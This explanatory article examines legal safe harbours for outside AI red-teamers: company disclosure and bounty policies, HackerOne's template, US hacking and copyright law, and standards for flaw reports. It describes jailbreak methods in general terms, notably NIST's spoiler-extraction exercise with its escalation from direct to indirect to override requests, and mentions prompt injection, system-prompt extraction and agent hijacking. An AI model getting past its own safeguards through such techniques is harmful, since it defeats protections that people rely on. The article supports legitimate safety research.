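# Legal safe harbours for AI safety testers and the alignment of data standards across borders

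## What is a safe harbour for AI testers?

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. A safe harbour for AI testers protects people who look for flaws in an AI model from outside the company that built it. The most direct way to learn whether a model will do something its developer forbids is to try to make it do that thing. Testers need protection because the attempt can breach the company's rules and sometimes the criminal law.

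Software companies had long made promises of this kind to outsiders who report security holes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers do the same. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the researchers who made the proposal.

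### Testing from outside

An independent tester is a person or organisation that tests an AI system without working for its developer, with or without an invitation. Much of this work is red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. In computer security, a red team has its target's permission to attack. AI researchers use the term more loosely, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who may lack explicit consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has not settled what red teaming should cover or how to judge the results.

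A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A pilot that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in the autumn of 2024 included a harmless example. Red teamers had to get spoilers out of a guide to television series that was supposed to withhold them. NIST's orientation slides suggested that they request key plot points, then approach the same content indirectly, then try to override or confuse the protections. A tester might ask how the last season ends, be refused, and then ask which characters a scriptwriter could still use in a sequel. If the second question gets the guide to reveal a spoiler, it is a jailbreak. Testers use the same method to find out whether a model will explain how to build a weapon or repeat a stranger's home address.

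*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for evaluation in its pilot, so the red teamers had no reason to fear a ban or legal action from the systems' owners. Many independent testers have no such arrangement. They open an ordinary account and accept the company's terms of service, including a usage policy. These policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit undesirable content, even when the content would be legal. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will write malware has to ask for malware, and the company can respond by closing the account or suing.

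Longpre and colleagues report that some companies have suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They also reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. According to Stanford HAI, company policies in early 2025 did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. It is harder to say how much research this deters. Longpre and colleagues offer only informal evidence, from conversations among themselves and with colleagues, which suggests that some testers avoid trouble by choosing milder attacks or by testing text rather than images.

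### Good faith, authorisation and disclosure

Every safe harbour has to distinguish researchers from attackers. Most do so using the concept of good-faith research, which means testing intended to find and fix flaws while avoiding harm to others. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of the US federal prosecutors' manual that covers computer hacking, contains an influential definition taken from a 2021 copyright proceeding. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

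That wording fits AI imperfectly. If a meal-planning chatbot gives a user with a nut allergy a recipe full of almonds, the result is dangerous, but nobody has breached any security. HackerOne runs programmes through which organisations receive flaw reports from outside researchers. Its template for AI, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, closes this gap with slightly broader wording that covers any potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This would protect a tester who found the almond recipe, whereas under the prosecutors' wording the tester would have to argue that bad dietary advice is a security flaw.

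Someone must also decide whether a test was in good faith. HackerOne holds that the organisation being tested should not decide alone, and that the two sides should refer to accepted research practice if they disagree. This is fairer to the tester than letting the company decide, but in borderline cases testers may learn only afterwards whether their work counted as good faith.

Authorisation is permission to access a computer system, and it usually decides whether access counts as hacking. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. This concept fits a stranger who breaks into a server better than it fits a chatbot user. The company has given the user an account and invited them to type, and the dispute is over what they typed. Whether breaking the terms of service cancels the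 permission is a separate legal question, and countries may well answer it differently.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it later on an agreed timetable. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw before others can exploit it, and gives the tester some assurance that the finding will become public. Safe harbours often protect testers only if they follow this process.

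### Four forms of protection

Protection for testers can be a statutory defence, a regulatory exemption, a prosecutors' policy or a contractual promise. These protections differ mainly in whom they bind.

A statutory defence is the strongest kind of safe harbour, because the legislature writes it into law and the country's courts must apply it. Woolslayer (2025) explains in *A Safer Future for Security Research* that a court cannot convict a researcher whose work met the defence's conditions, even if the researcher did everything the offence consists of, including gaining unauthorised access. Britain's government has said it may add such a defence to its Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Jen Ellis, a consultant who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record in May 2026 that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. In Portugal, a decree-law of December 2025 already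 has much the same effect. It exempts from punishment people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith, on conditions that include reporting the vulnerability immediately and deleting, within ten days of the repair, any data they obtained.

Officials grant a regulatory exemption under a power that the legislature has given them. American copyright law, for instance, forbids people to bypass the digital locks on protected works, and every three years officials decide which activities to exempt. Good-faith security research has an exemption, and a chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to extend it to AI safety work. Such an exemption binds courts as a statute would, but it can lapse, and it covers only the one prohibition that the officials have power to relax. The copyright exemption therefore does not protect testers from liability under hacking law.

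Under a prosecutors' policy, the law stays the same but prosecutors agree not to enforce it in certain cases. The Department of Justice manual says federal prosecutors should decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows good-faith security research. The policy binds only those prosecutors, and the manual states that it creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court. The department can change the policy without asking Congress. Companies can still bring civil claims under the same Act, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out.

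The weakest safe harbour is a contractual promise by the company whose system is being tested. An organisation that adopts the HackerOne statement promises to waive, "on a limited basis", any of its terms that would interfere with good-faith AI research. It also promises not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities and, if someone else brings a case against them, to state on request that the research was done in good faith. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, and it does not bind third parties. Someone testing a chatbot that runs on another company's model may therefore need a promise from each company.

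This ranking by legal reach understates the value of the contractual promise in two ways. First, the promise can also change a tester's position under criminal law. If hacking means access without permission, a company that grants permission in advance has removed much of the basis for a charge. The safe harbour of GitHub, the software-hosting company, declares research within its policy to be "authorized" conduct under the US hacking and copyright statutes. Second, the harm a tester is most likely to face is a closed account, and a defence to a criminal charge does not reopen it. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed adding a technical safe harbour to the legal one, in which a company promises not to suspend or block the accounts of good-faith testers.

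Legislators could protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends safe harbours that cover both, with company commitments as a stopgap until legislation arrives. It also warns that a carelessly drafted safe harbour could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm within the scope of an audit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favoured safe harbours for outside evaluators, as a way to learn more about AI models than their developers disclose.

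### Other things called a safe harbour

In debates on AI liability, "safe harbour" often means protection for developers. A developer that follows a recognised standard or submits to an audit would be shielded from some lawsuits over harm its models cause. This can conflict with a safe harbour for testers, because protecting testers helps expose flaws, while protecting developers can reduce their liability for those flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that there may be a case for shielding developers, especially where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that even best practice could not prevent. However, it warns against granting a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

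"Safe Harbour" was also the name of an arrangement between the European Union and the United States. From 2000 until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015, it allowed American companies that signed up to a set of privacy principles to receive personal data from Europe. It had nothing to do with testing, but it turns up in searches on the subject because testers also send personal data across borders. From here on, "safe harbour" without further description means protection for testers.

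### Data standards and data protection law

A tester with full legal protection still has to get the findings to someone who can use them. Testers usually do this with a flaw report, a structured record of a weakness in an AI system, whether or not the weakness has caused harm. An incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

A data standard is an agreed way to define, describe, record or exchange data. AI testing lacks a common one. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found forms that ranged from 7 fields to 53, with categories of harm that did not correspond between forms. Most of the systems recorded only the model's name or left further details to free text. Developers told the researchers that a name is not enough. "Claude", for example, covers several model families and versions,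 available through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and an engineer who does not know which of these produced a fault may be unable to reproduce it. When one flaw affects many companies' models, the finder has to fill in a different form for each company, because recipients do not pass reports on by default.

The remedy for differences between countries is harmonisation, which means making their rules or standards the same, or compatible enough that one record satisfies them all. Mutual recognition is a looser alternative in which each country keeps its own rules but accepts what was tested, reported or authorised under the other's.

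Data protection law governs whether, and on what conditions, someone may collect, keep, use or send information about identifiable people. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A data standard specifies only how to record information, so a log can follow a standard in every field and still be unlawful to send abroad because it contains a private person's phone number. If everything personal is removed, the log may be lawful to send but useless to the recipient because nobody noted which version of the model produced it.

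### A test in Lisbon

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon opens an account with an American company's chatbot and tests it in Portuguese, since safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge on bias that Singapore ran across nine countries and languages. Several of the researcher's jailbreaks succeed, and some of the outputs contain personal data, including names, an address and what looks like a medical detail. The researcher wants to send the logs to a colleague in Seoul, who could check whether the same inputs work in Korean.

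This is ordinary testing, but almost every step raises a legal question. Did the company's terms allow the test, and may the company close the account? Could an American prosecutor or court treat the jailbreaks as unauthorised access, even though the researcher never left Portugal? The Portuguese exemption protects people who look for vulnerabilities, but does a chatbot's disclosure of an address count as a vulnerability under a cybercrime law? If it does, does the exemption have any legal effect in the United States, or protect the colleague who repeats the test from South Korea?

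The people whose details appear in the logs have not agreed to be included, and the model may have invented some of those details. The researcher needs to know whether the law allows them to keep the logs and send them outside the European Union. The logs also need to show the colleague in Seoul which version of the chatbot was running, with what settings, and whether a given Portuguese answer was harmful or merely rude. If the company repairs the flaw, the Portuguese condition on deletion starts to run, and the researcher would then need to know what to erase and what the colleague could still keep.

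## What do AI companies allow outsiders to test?

The first obstacle for the researcher in Lisbon is the company that runs the chatbot, which can close an account without going to court. Large AI companies now commonly invite outsiders to look for security holes and pay them for what they find, but they are much more cautious about people who get a model to produce harmful output.

### How far company rules deter testing

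The fullest account of the problem dates from early 2024, when Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main system, they checked whether outsiders could get deeper access than ordinary users, and whether the company had an access programme for researchers, a legal safe harbour or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They also checked whether the company explained how it enforces its usage policy, gave users reasons when it blocked them, and let them appeal.

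OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours written for traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though the researchers still found its limits ambiguous. Cohere had no safe harbour, but its usage policy allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any harmful output immediately. Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered testers no legal protection. Enforcement was hard to predict at all of these companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement methods in any detail, only Google and Inflection gave blocked users some explanation, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

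Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how careful those tests were. In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. It also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

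The evidence that such measures deter other people is weaker. It rests partly on informal discussions, which suggest that many researchers wait to see how a company treats the first person to try something, and that some share sensitive findings only with close contacts. The authors acknowledge that this sample is skewed. It leaves out researchers who avoided the field or gave up for fear of liability, which could make deterrence look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the people in the sample were largely those asking for a safe harbour, and they did not count abandoned projects. Their account makes it credible that some researchers hold back, but it does not show how many.

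Longpre and colleagues report that most of this research focused on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's models. Researchers can download Llama and run it on their own machines, so they have no account that the company could suspend. OpenAI's models were powerful and widely used, and the company often enforced its rules laxly. Fear of suspension could explain part of this pattern, but so could convenience.

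In the opinion piece *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers may not feel safe reporting a jailbreak, because finding one breaches the usage policy and the company's safe harbour may not cover it. Both test models themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. xAI had not threatened him, but researchers who expect to be ignored have little reason to take even a small legal risk.

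The risk of a lawsuit looks small on the available record. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave name an AI company that has sued a good-faith tester. The nearest example in either work comes from the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which OpenAI sought to have dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was the defendant in that case, and a large publisher seeking damages is in a different position from a student reporting a flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* adds that the US Copyright Office thinks several common AI testing techniques do not break the law on digital locks.

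Testers also continue to publish many jailbreaks. A researcher who co-wrote the 2026 article found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested, using simple combinations of public techniques. Fear of legal action therefore does not seem to have stopped testers from working. Still, the shortage of lawsuits could partly reflect caution, since people who avoid the riskiest tests give companies less reason to sue. Software companies have also sued security researchers or threatened them with legal action in the past, so the fear has some basis. The evidence supports concern about closed accounts and unanswered reports much better than concern about being sued.

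### What the companies now promise

Most AI companies have not said whether outsiders may test for AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 96 had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws explicitly. Policies that did address AI flaws usually accepted those that resembled conventional security problems. Model extraction (copying a model by studying its outputs) was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read) 71%, compared with 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaks.

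Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents involving these companies. Most concerned harmful or misleading content, the kind of problem companies are least likely to accept reports about.

A company that puts jailbreaks "out of scope" may mean only that it will not pay for them, or also that its promise not to sue does not cover them. OpenAI treated the two separately in its security bounty rules, as they stood on Bugcrowd in July 2024. It refused to pay for jailbreaks or for getting a model to write malicious code, saying these are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", but it extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" that followed the policy. Testers had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025)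 still referred researchers to the bounty page for detailed rules.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety problems. It pays, for example, for an attack in which text planted by a stranger hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak their private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for ways of evading account suspensions, but the announcement contains no promise about testers' own accounts. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may consider other flaws individually if they lead directly to user harm and it can take a specific step to fix them.

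The new programme extends paid testing beyond conventional security but still excludes most harmful answers. OpenAI likewise excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for software vulnerabilities, and directs people to other channels.

Anthropic's rules are harder for a jailbreak tester to rely on. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", although the company invites people to email it about jailbreaks. The rules of its public bug bounty, dated May 2026, also put jailbreaks out of scope and give an email address for them. Anthropic promises no legal action against someone who "in our sole determination" makes a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. Because the policy excludes adversarial testing, a tester who emails Anthropic about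 a jailbreak cannot be sure that the promise applies.

The conditions also reflect the policy's origins in conventional security. Researchers may exploit a vulnerability only as far as necessary to prove it exists, and may not keep any data they collect. These limits make sense for someone who accidentally gains access to a customer database, but someone measuring how often a jailbreak works has to repeat it many times and keep the answers. Anthropic tells researchers they may report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and says it supports publication once the two sides have agreed on timing. However, researchers must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaw.

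Anthropic has been more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a reporting channel that it created after the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5. The suspension came within days of the model's launch, reportedly because of its cyber capabilities. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure and want Anthropic to treat jailbreaks that help with other dangers, including biological and chemical weapons, the same way.

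They go too far in claiming that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for anyone who finds a universal jailbreak that elicits information about biological threats, though the form is no substitute for a promise about how the company will treat the sender.

Google began earlier than most, announcing a bug bounty specifically for generative AI in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared such programmes in *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). It found that by July 2025 Google was accepting reports of prompt attacks and the extraction of training data, but not jailbreaks. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes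 long-term work across several disciplines. It expects users to report bad answers through the product itself. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could label an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but could not describe the method that had produced it.

They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This technical disagreement matters for bounties, since a company may reasonably hesitate to pay for every variation of a problem it cannot fix. It matters much less for legal protection, because a company can still promise not to sue people who report problems it cannot fix.

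The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's bounty was limited to privacy and security issues in 2025, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026. Meta's earlier safe harbour covered only security research and let Meta decide whether testers had acted in good faith. Testers could avoid the risk of suspension by downloading a Llama model, but they still had to accept a licence. Under the Llama 2 licence, users lost their right to the model if they used its outputs in intellectual property litigation.

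xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, directs security flaws to its HackerOne bounty and jailbreaks to a separate email address, the one from which Barton-Cooper received the automated reply.

GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting subsidiary, makes one of the clearest promises to security researchers. It says it will not bring civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its bounty policy, or notify law enforcement. The promise applies to research on GitHub's own products, so it may not cover Microsoft's chatbots.

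The table compares these promises. Dates show when a policy or a review of it was published, and "unclear" means the policies and reviews don't settle the point.

| Company | Does it cover safety flaws? | Does it promise not to sue? | Does it protect accounts? | Does it allow publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some, such as hijacked agents; jailbreaks only in private campaigns (2026) | Yes, including for research on model behaviour (2024) | No promise in the safety bounty announcement (2026) | With OpenAI's approval, which it aims to give within 90 days (2024) |
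| Anthropic | Not in the public bounty; separate channels for some jailbreaks (2026) | Yes, for vulnerability research that Anthropic judges to be in good faith (2026) | No promise (2026) | After written confirmation (2026) |
| Google | Some, such as prompt attacks; not jailbreaks (2025) | Longpre and colleagues found no promise (2024) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | No, only privacy and security (2025) | For security research, at Meta's discretion (2024) | Unclear | Unclear |
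| xAI | Takes reports by email, outside its bounty (2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft (GitHub only) | No, only security | Yes | Limited exemption from site rules | Encourages coordinated disclosure |

### HackerOne's standard promise

A tester who works on several companies' models must interpret a different policy for each. In January 2026, HackerOne offered a common policy text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). It supplements HackerOne's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers conventional security research.

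The opening clause declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity". This is the most valuable part for a tester who asks a chatbot to write malware, because permission is central to hacking law. To qualify, the tester must report the research while the programme is active. People who test a model thoroughly and find nothing may not think to file a report, which would leave them unprotected even though they too have broken the usage policy.

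By waiving its terms, the company gives up its right to treat the request in the malware example as a breach of contract, but only for the purposes of the research. Its promise not to sue also covers bypassing the technical measures that protect the system. If someone else takes the tester to court, the company will vouch for the tester's good faith only as far as it has the relevant information, and it does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

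In return, the tester must meet the statement's definition of good faith. HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside it include withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, extracting sensitive data, and copying the model to build a competing product. Anyone planning a borderline test should ask the company first, though this gives the company a chance to object to an embarrassing test before it happens.

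The text does not include a technical safe harbour. An automated filter may still close a tester's account, and the company has not promised to reopen it, although it would find it awkward to justify suspending someone for breaking a rule it had waived. The text also does not give testers a right to publish.

The statement is also unclear about which systems it covers. One clause covers AI systems that the company owns or controls, while another refers to "the AI system in scope". HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance explains that adopting the statement does not change a programme's scope. If a company adopts it but leaves its newest model out of scope, the first clause might protect someone who tests that model, but the second might not.

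Only this guidance, not the statement itself, includes HackerOne's rules that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith and should not withdraw protection retroactively. These rules would matter most in a dispute, so a tester would be better off if the company put them in its own policy.

HackerOne's records list the Gold Standard Safe Harbor for an earlier Anthropic (2026) programme, which closed to new reports in May 2026. But the programme's text gave Anthropic "sole determination" of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, contrary to HackerOne's guidance. A researcher relying on the safe harbour would have had to work out whether its wording or the programme's prevailed.

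It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne applies the Gold Standard to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI safe harbour. The launch announcement named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any adopters. The May 2026 record of Anthropic's current bounty has a blank where adoption of the AI safe harbour would appear, so Anthropic had apparently not adopted it by then. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to its request for comment.

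HackerOne has a commercial interest in the safe harbour. It sells bug bounties and AI red teaming, and it offers the safe harbour to its customers, who are the companies being tested. It benefits from more testing through its platform and from wording that customers' lawyers will accept. This is a reason to discount its claim that the framework "removes that friction" from AI testing, for which it offered no evidence at launch, but it doesn't make the promise less useful to a tester whose target has adopted it.

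### Testing by invitation

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes often let selected people look for them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic was then starting to test one by invitation only.

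Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now takes applications on a rolling basis and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model with Anthropic's latest safeguards, then look for a technique that gets detailed answers. Anthropic has authorised these attacks in advance, which solves the problem of permission.

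Outsiders can apply to OpenAI through several routes. CyberScoop reports that the company selects experts for its red-teaming network through an application process and commissions work from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate programme takes applications from researchers who study safety and misuse. In December 2024 OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to new models, which the Future of Life Institute lists as a one-off arrangement with no announced payments. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how the EU's code of practice for AI developers also relies on outside evaluators whom the developers bring in.

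One objection to these programmes is that the company chooses who takes part. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's programmes, while applicants without connections may never hear back. This impression comes from the same informal discussions as their evidence on deterrence. They also suggest that companies may simply have too few staff to deal with the applications. Even if selection were fair, the company would still decide what people test and when they stop.

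The company may also control what the public learns. Participants in Anthropic's programme must sign an NDA and may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish the data they submit. OpenAI's NDA for its private bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They point out that many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and that these agreements do not clearly allow a participant to warn the other companies.

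AI companies also judge how serious a reported flaw is. Anthropic uses an internal scale to decide how much a jailbreak is worth, and the two authors argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave's own organisation has good contacts at the leading companies, yet finds that they dispute how serious its reported flaws are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

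Companies have good reasons for some of this control. A public set of questions designed to extract dangerous biological information would help people who want to cause harm, and so would a working jailbreak that the company has not yet fixed, so it is reasonable to vet participants and delay publication. A permanent ban on describing a weakness that no longer exists, even in general terms, is harder to justify. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to discuss their work at a high level once the weakness is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. This would preserve most of the security benefit while making it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result.

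Invited testing can still improve a company's public standing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI received only a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The credit for external testing is deserved, because outside testers with close access to a model can find things that the public cannot. But the number of invited testers is a poor measure of openness if those testers need the company's permission to publish.

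### What no company can promise

Even a generous promise binds only the company that makes it. Longpre and colleagues note that a company's safe harbour protects researchers from civil claims but not from criminal liability. A company can say that it authorised a test and decline to report the tester, but prosecutors may learn of the test another way, such as from the tester's own publication, and decide for themselves whether to prosecute. In some countries, it is illegal to knowingly generate certain outputs, particularly some images, even if the company agreed. Anthropic also makes its promise subject to its own legal obligations, so it could comply with a court order to hand over a tester's records.

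A company also cannot waive other people's legal claims, such as those of a stranger whose medical details a model reveals during a test. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes systems run by its suppliers, even those at an Anthropic web address. The problem grows as AI agents start to act on other companies' websites. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some attacks that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, but testers must comply with the terms of any third party involved. Someone who tests whether a shopping agent will leak a customer's card number may have OpenAI's permission to attack the agent but still need the shop's permission to do so on its website.

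## Can testing an AI model break US law?

Anyone who tests an AI model in the United States without the company's permission has to work out how courts would apply laws that Congress passed long before chatbots existed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 targets people who break into computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 covers breaking the digital locks on films, games and software. Companies can also sue over broken contracts, stolen secrets or deception.

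Jailbreaking a hosted chatbot, meaning one that runs on the company's own computers, looks like the safest of three acts a tester might try. Opening a new account to carry on after the company bans the tester is riskier under hacking law than under copyright law. Extracting something the company keeps to itself gives the company the most grounds for a claim. The tester might extract the hidden instructions that steer the chatbot, its training data, or enough answers to build a copy of the model.

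### Hacking law

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, someone acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to use a computer at all, like a person who logs in with a stolen password. Someone "exceeds authorized access" if they have permission to use the computer but obtain information from it that they are not entitled to obtain. A tester with an ordinary chatbot account has permission to use the chatbot, so "exceeds authorized access" matters more for jailbreaks.

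For years, courts disagreed about whether people exceeded their access by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a tester's legal risk therefore depended on where in the country the case was heard. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because people exceed their access only if they enter parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. If the gate is up, going through it for a bad reason does not make the access a crime under this Act.

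The Court did not decide whether a company can legally close off access with a contract alone or needs a technical barrier. This matters to testers because a usage policy that forbids jailbreaks is only a contract.

A federal trial court in Washington had already considered contract terms in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms prohibited this. The academics challenged the Act as a violation of their right to free speech. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, explain that in 2018 the court recognised a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities". In 2020 it dismissed the case because it found that the Act did not cover the research. The ruling helps a tester who breaks a usage policy,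 but other courts do not have to follow it.

It is less clear how *Van Buren* applies to a prompt. A company could argue that its safeguards are a closed gate, and that a jailbreak gets the tester through to answers they are not entitled to see. The tester could reply that they typed a message into the box provided and the chatbot answered it. If the answer is malware, the tester seems to have the better argument, because the model generated it in response to the prompt and the company was not keeping it in a restricted file. The tester's argument is much weaker if the prompt gets an AI agent to open another customer's documents, because those are in the kind of restricted area that the Court described.

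Hidden instructions fall between these cases. The company stores them and does not intend users to read them, but often the only barrier is the model's training to refuse. A court could reasonably treat that refusal as a gate, or as something users are allowed to try to talk the model out of.

The Act also punishes people who damage a computer by sending it commands or data, and damage includes making a system less reliable or less available. An ordinary jailbreak affects only the tester's own conversation, but overloading the service, or feeding it false data that it later learns from, could affect everyone who uses it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* describes this provision as a concern for researchers too.

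A ban changes a tester's legal position because it withdraws permission. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. Power Ventures had kept using Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its internet address. The court held that this was access without authorisation, although breaking Facebook's terms of use would not have been enough on its own. An automated suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and a company that lets almost anyone sign up may find it harder to show that it shut a particular person out. But a tester who has received such a letter cannot count on *Van Buren* or *Sandvig* for protection if they open another account.

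### The Justice Department's policy

Federal prosecutors seem unlikely to charge anyone over an ordinary jailbreak. In May 2022, the Department of Justice put in writing its long-standing informal policy against charging good-faith security research, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. The written policy probably changed little in practice, according to the legal commentary on Mondaq.

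Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) reports that, under the policy, the department will also not prosecute most people who merely exceed what a contract allows. The department's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which the *Sandvig* researchers planned to do. The policy is less reassuring for someone who returns after a ban, because the prosecutors' manual treats people as unauthorised once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission, for instance in a written demand to stop that they received and understood.

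The policy's definition of good faith, as reprinted in Legal News, covers research that protects "devices, machines, or online services". A hosted chatbot is an online service, so it fits that part of the definition, but a racist answer or the almond recipe may not count as a security flaw.

The policy does not mention AI, and there is no public sign that the department has extended it to AI. The department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024, stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. This suggests that some prosecutors are sympathetic, but a letter to another agency is not a promise to testers. The 2022 announcement is now in the department's web archive, but archiving it did not repeal the policy, which is part of the manual. As JD Supra's *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Charging* notes, prosecutors must consult the computer crime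 section before they bring charges. This should make local offices less likely to interpret the policy in their own way.

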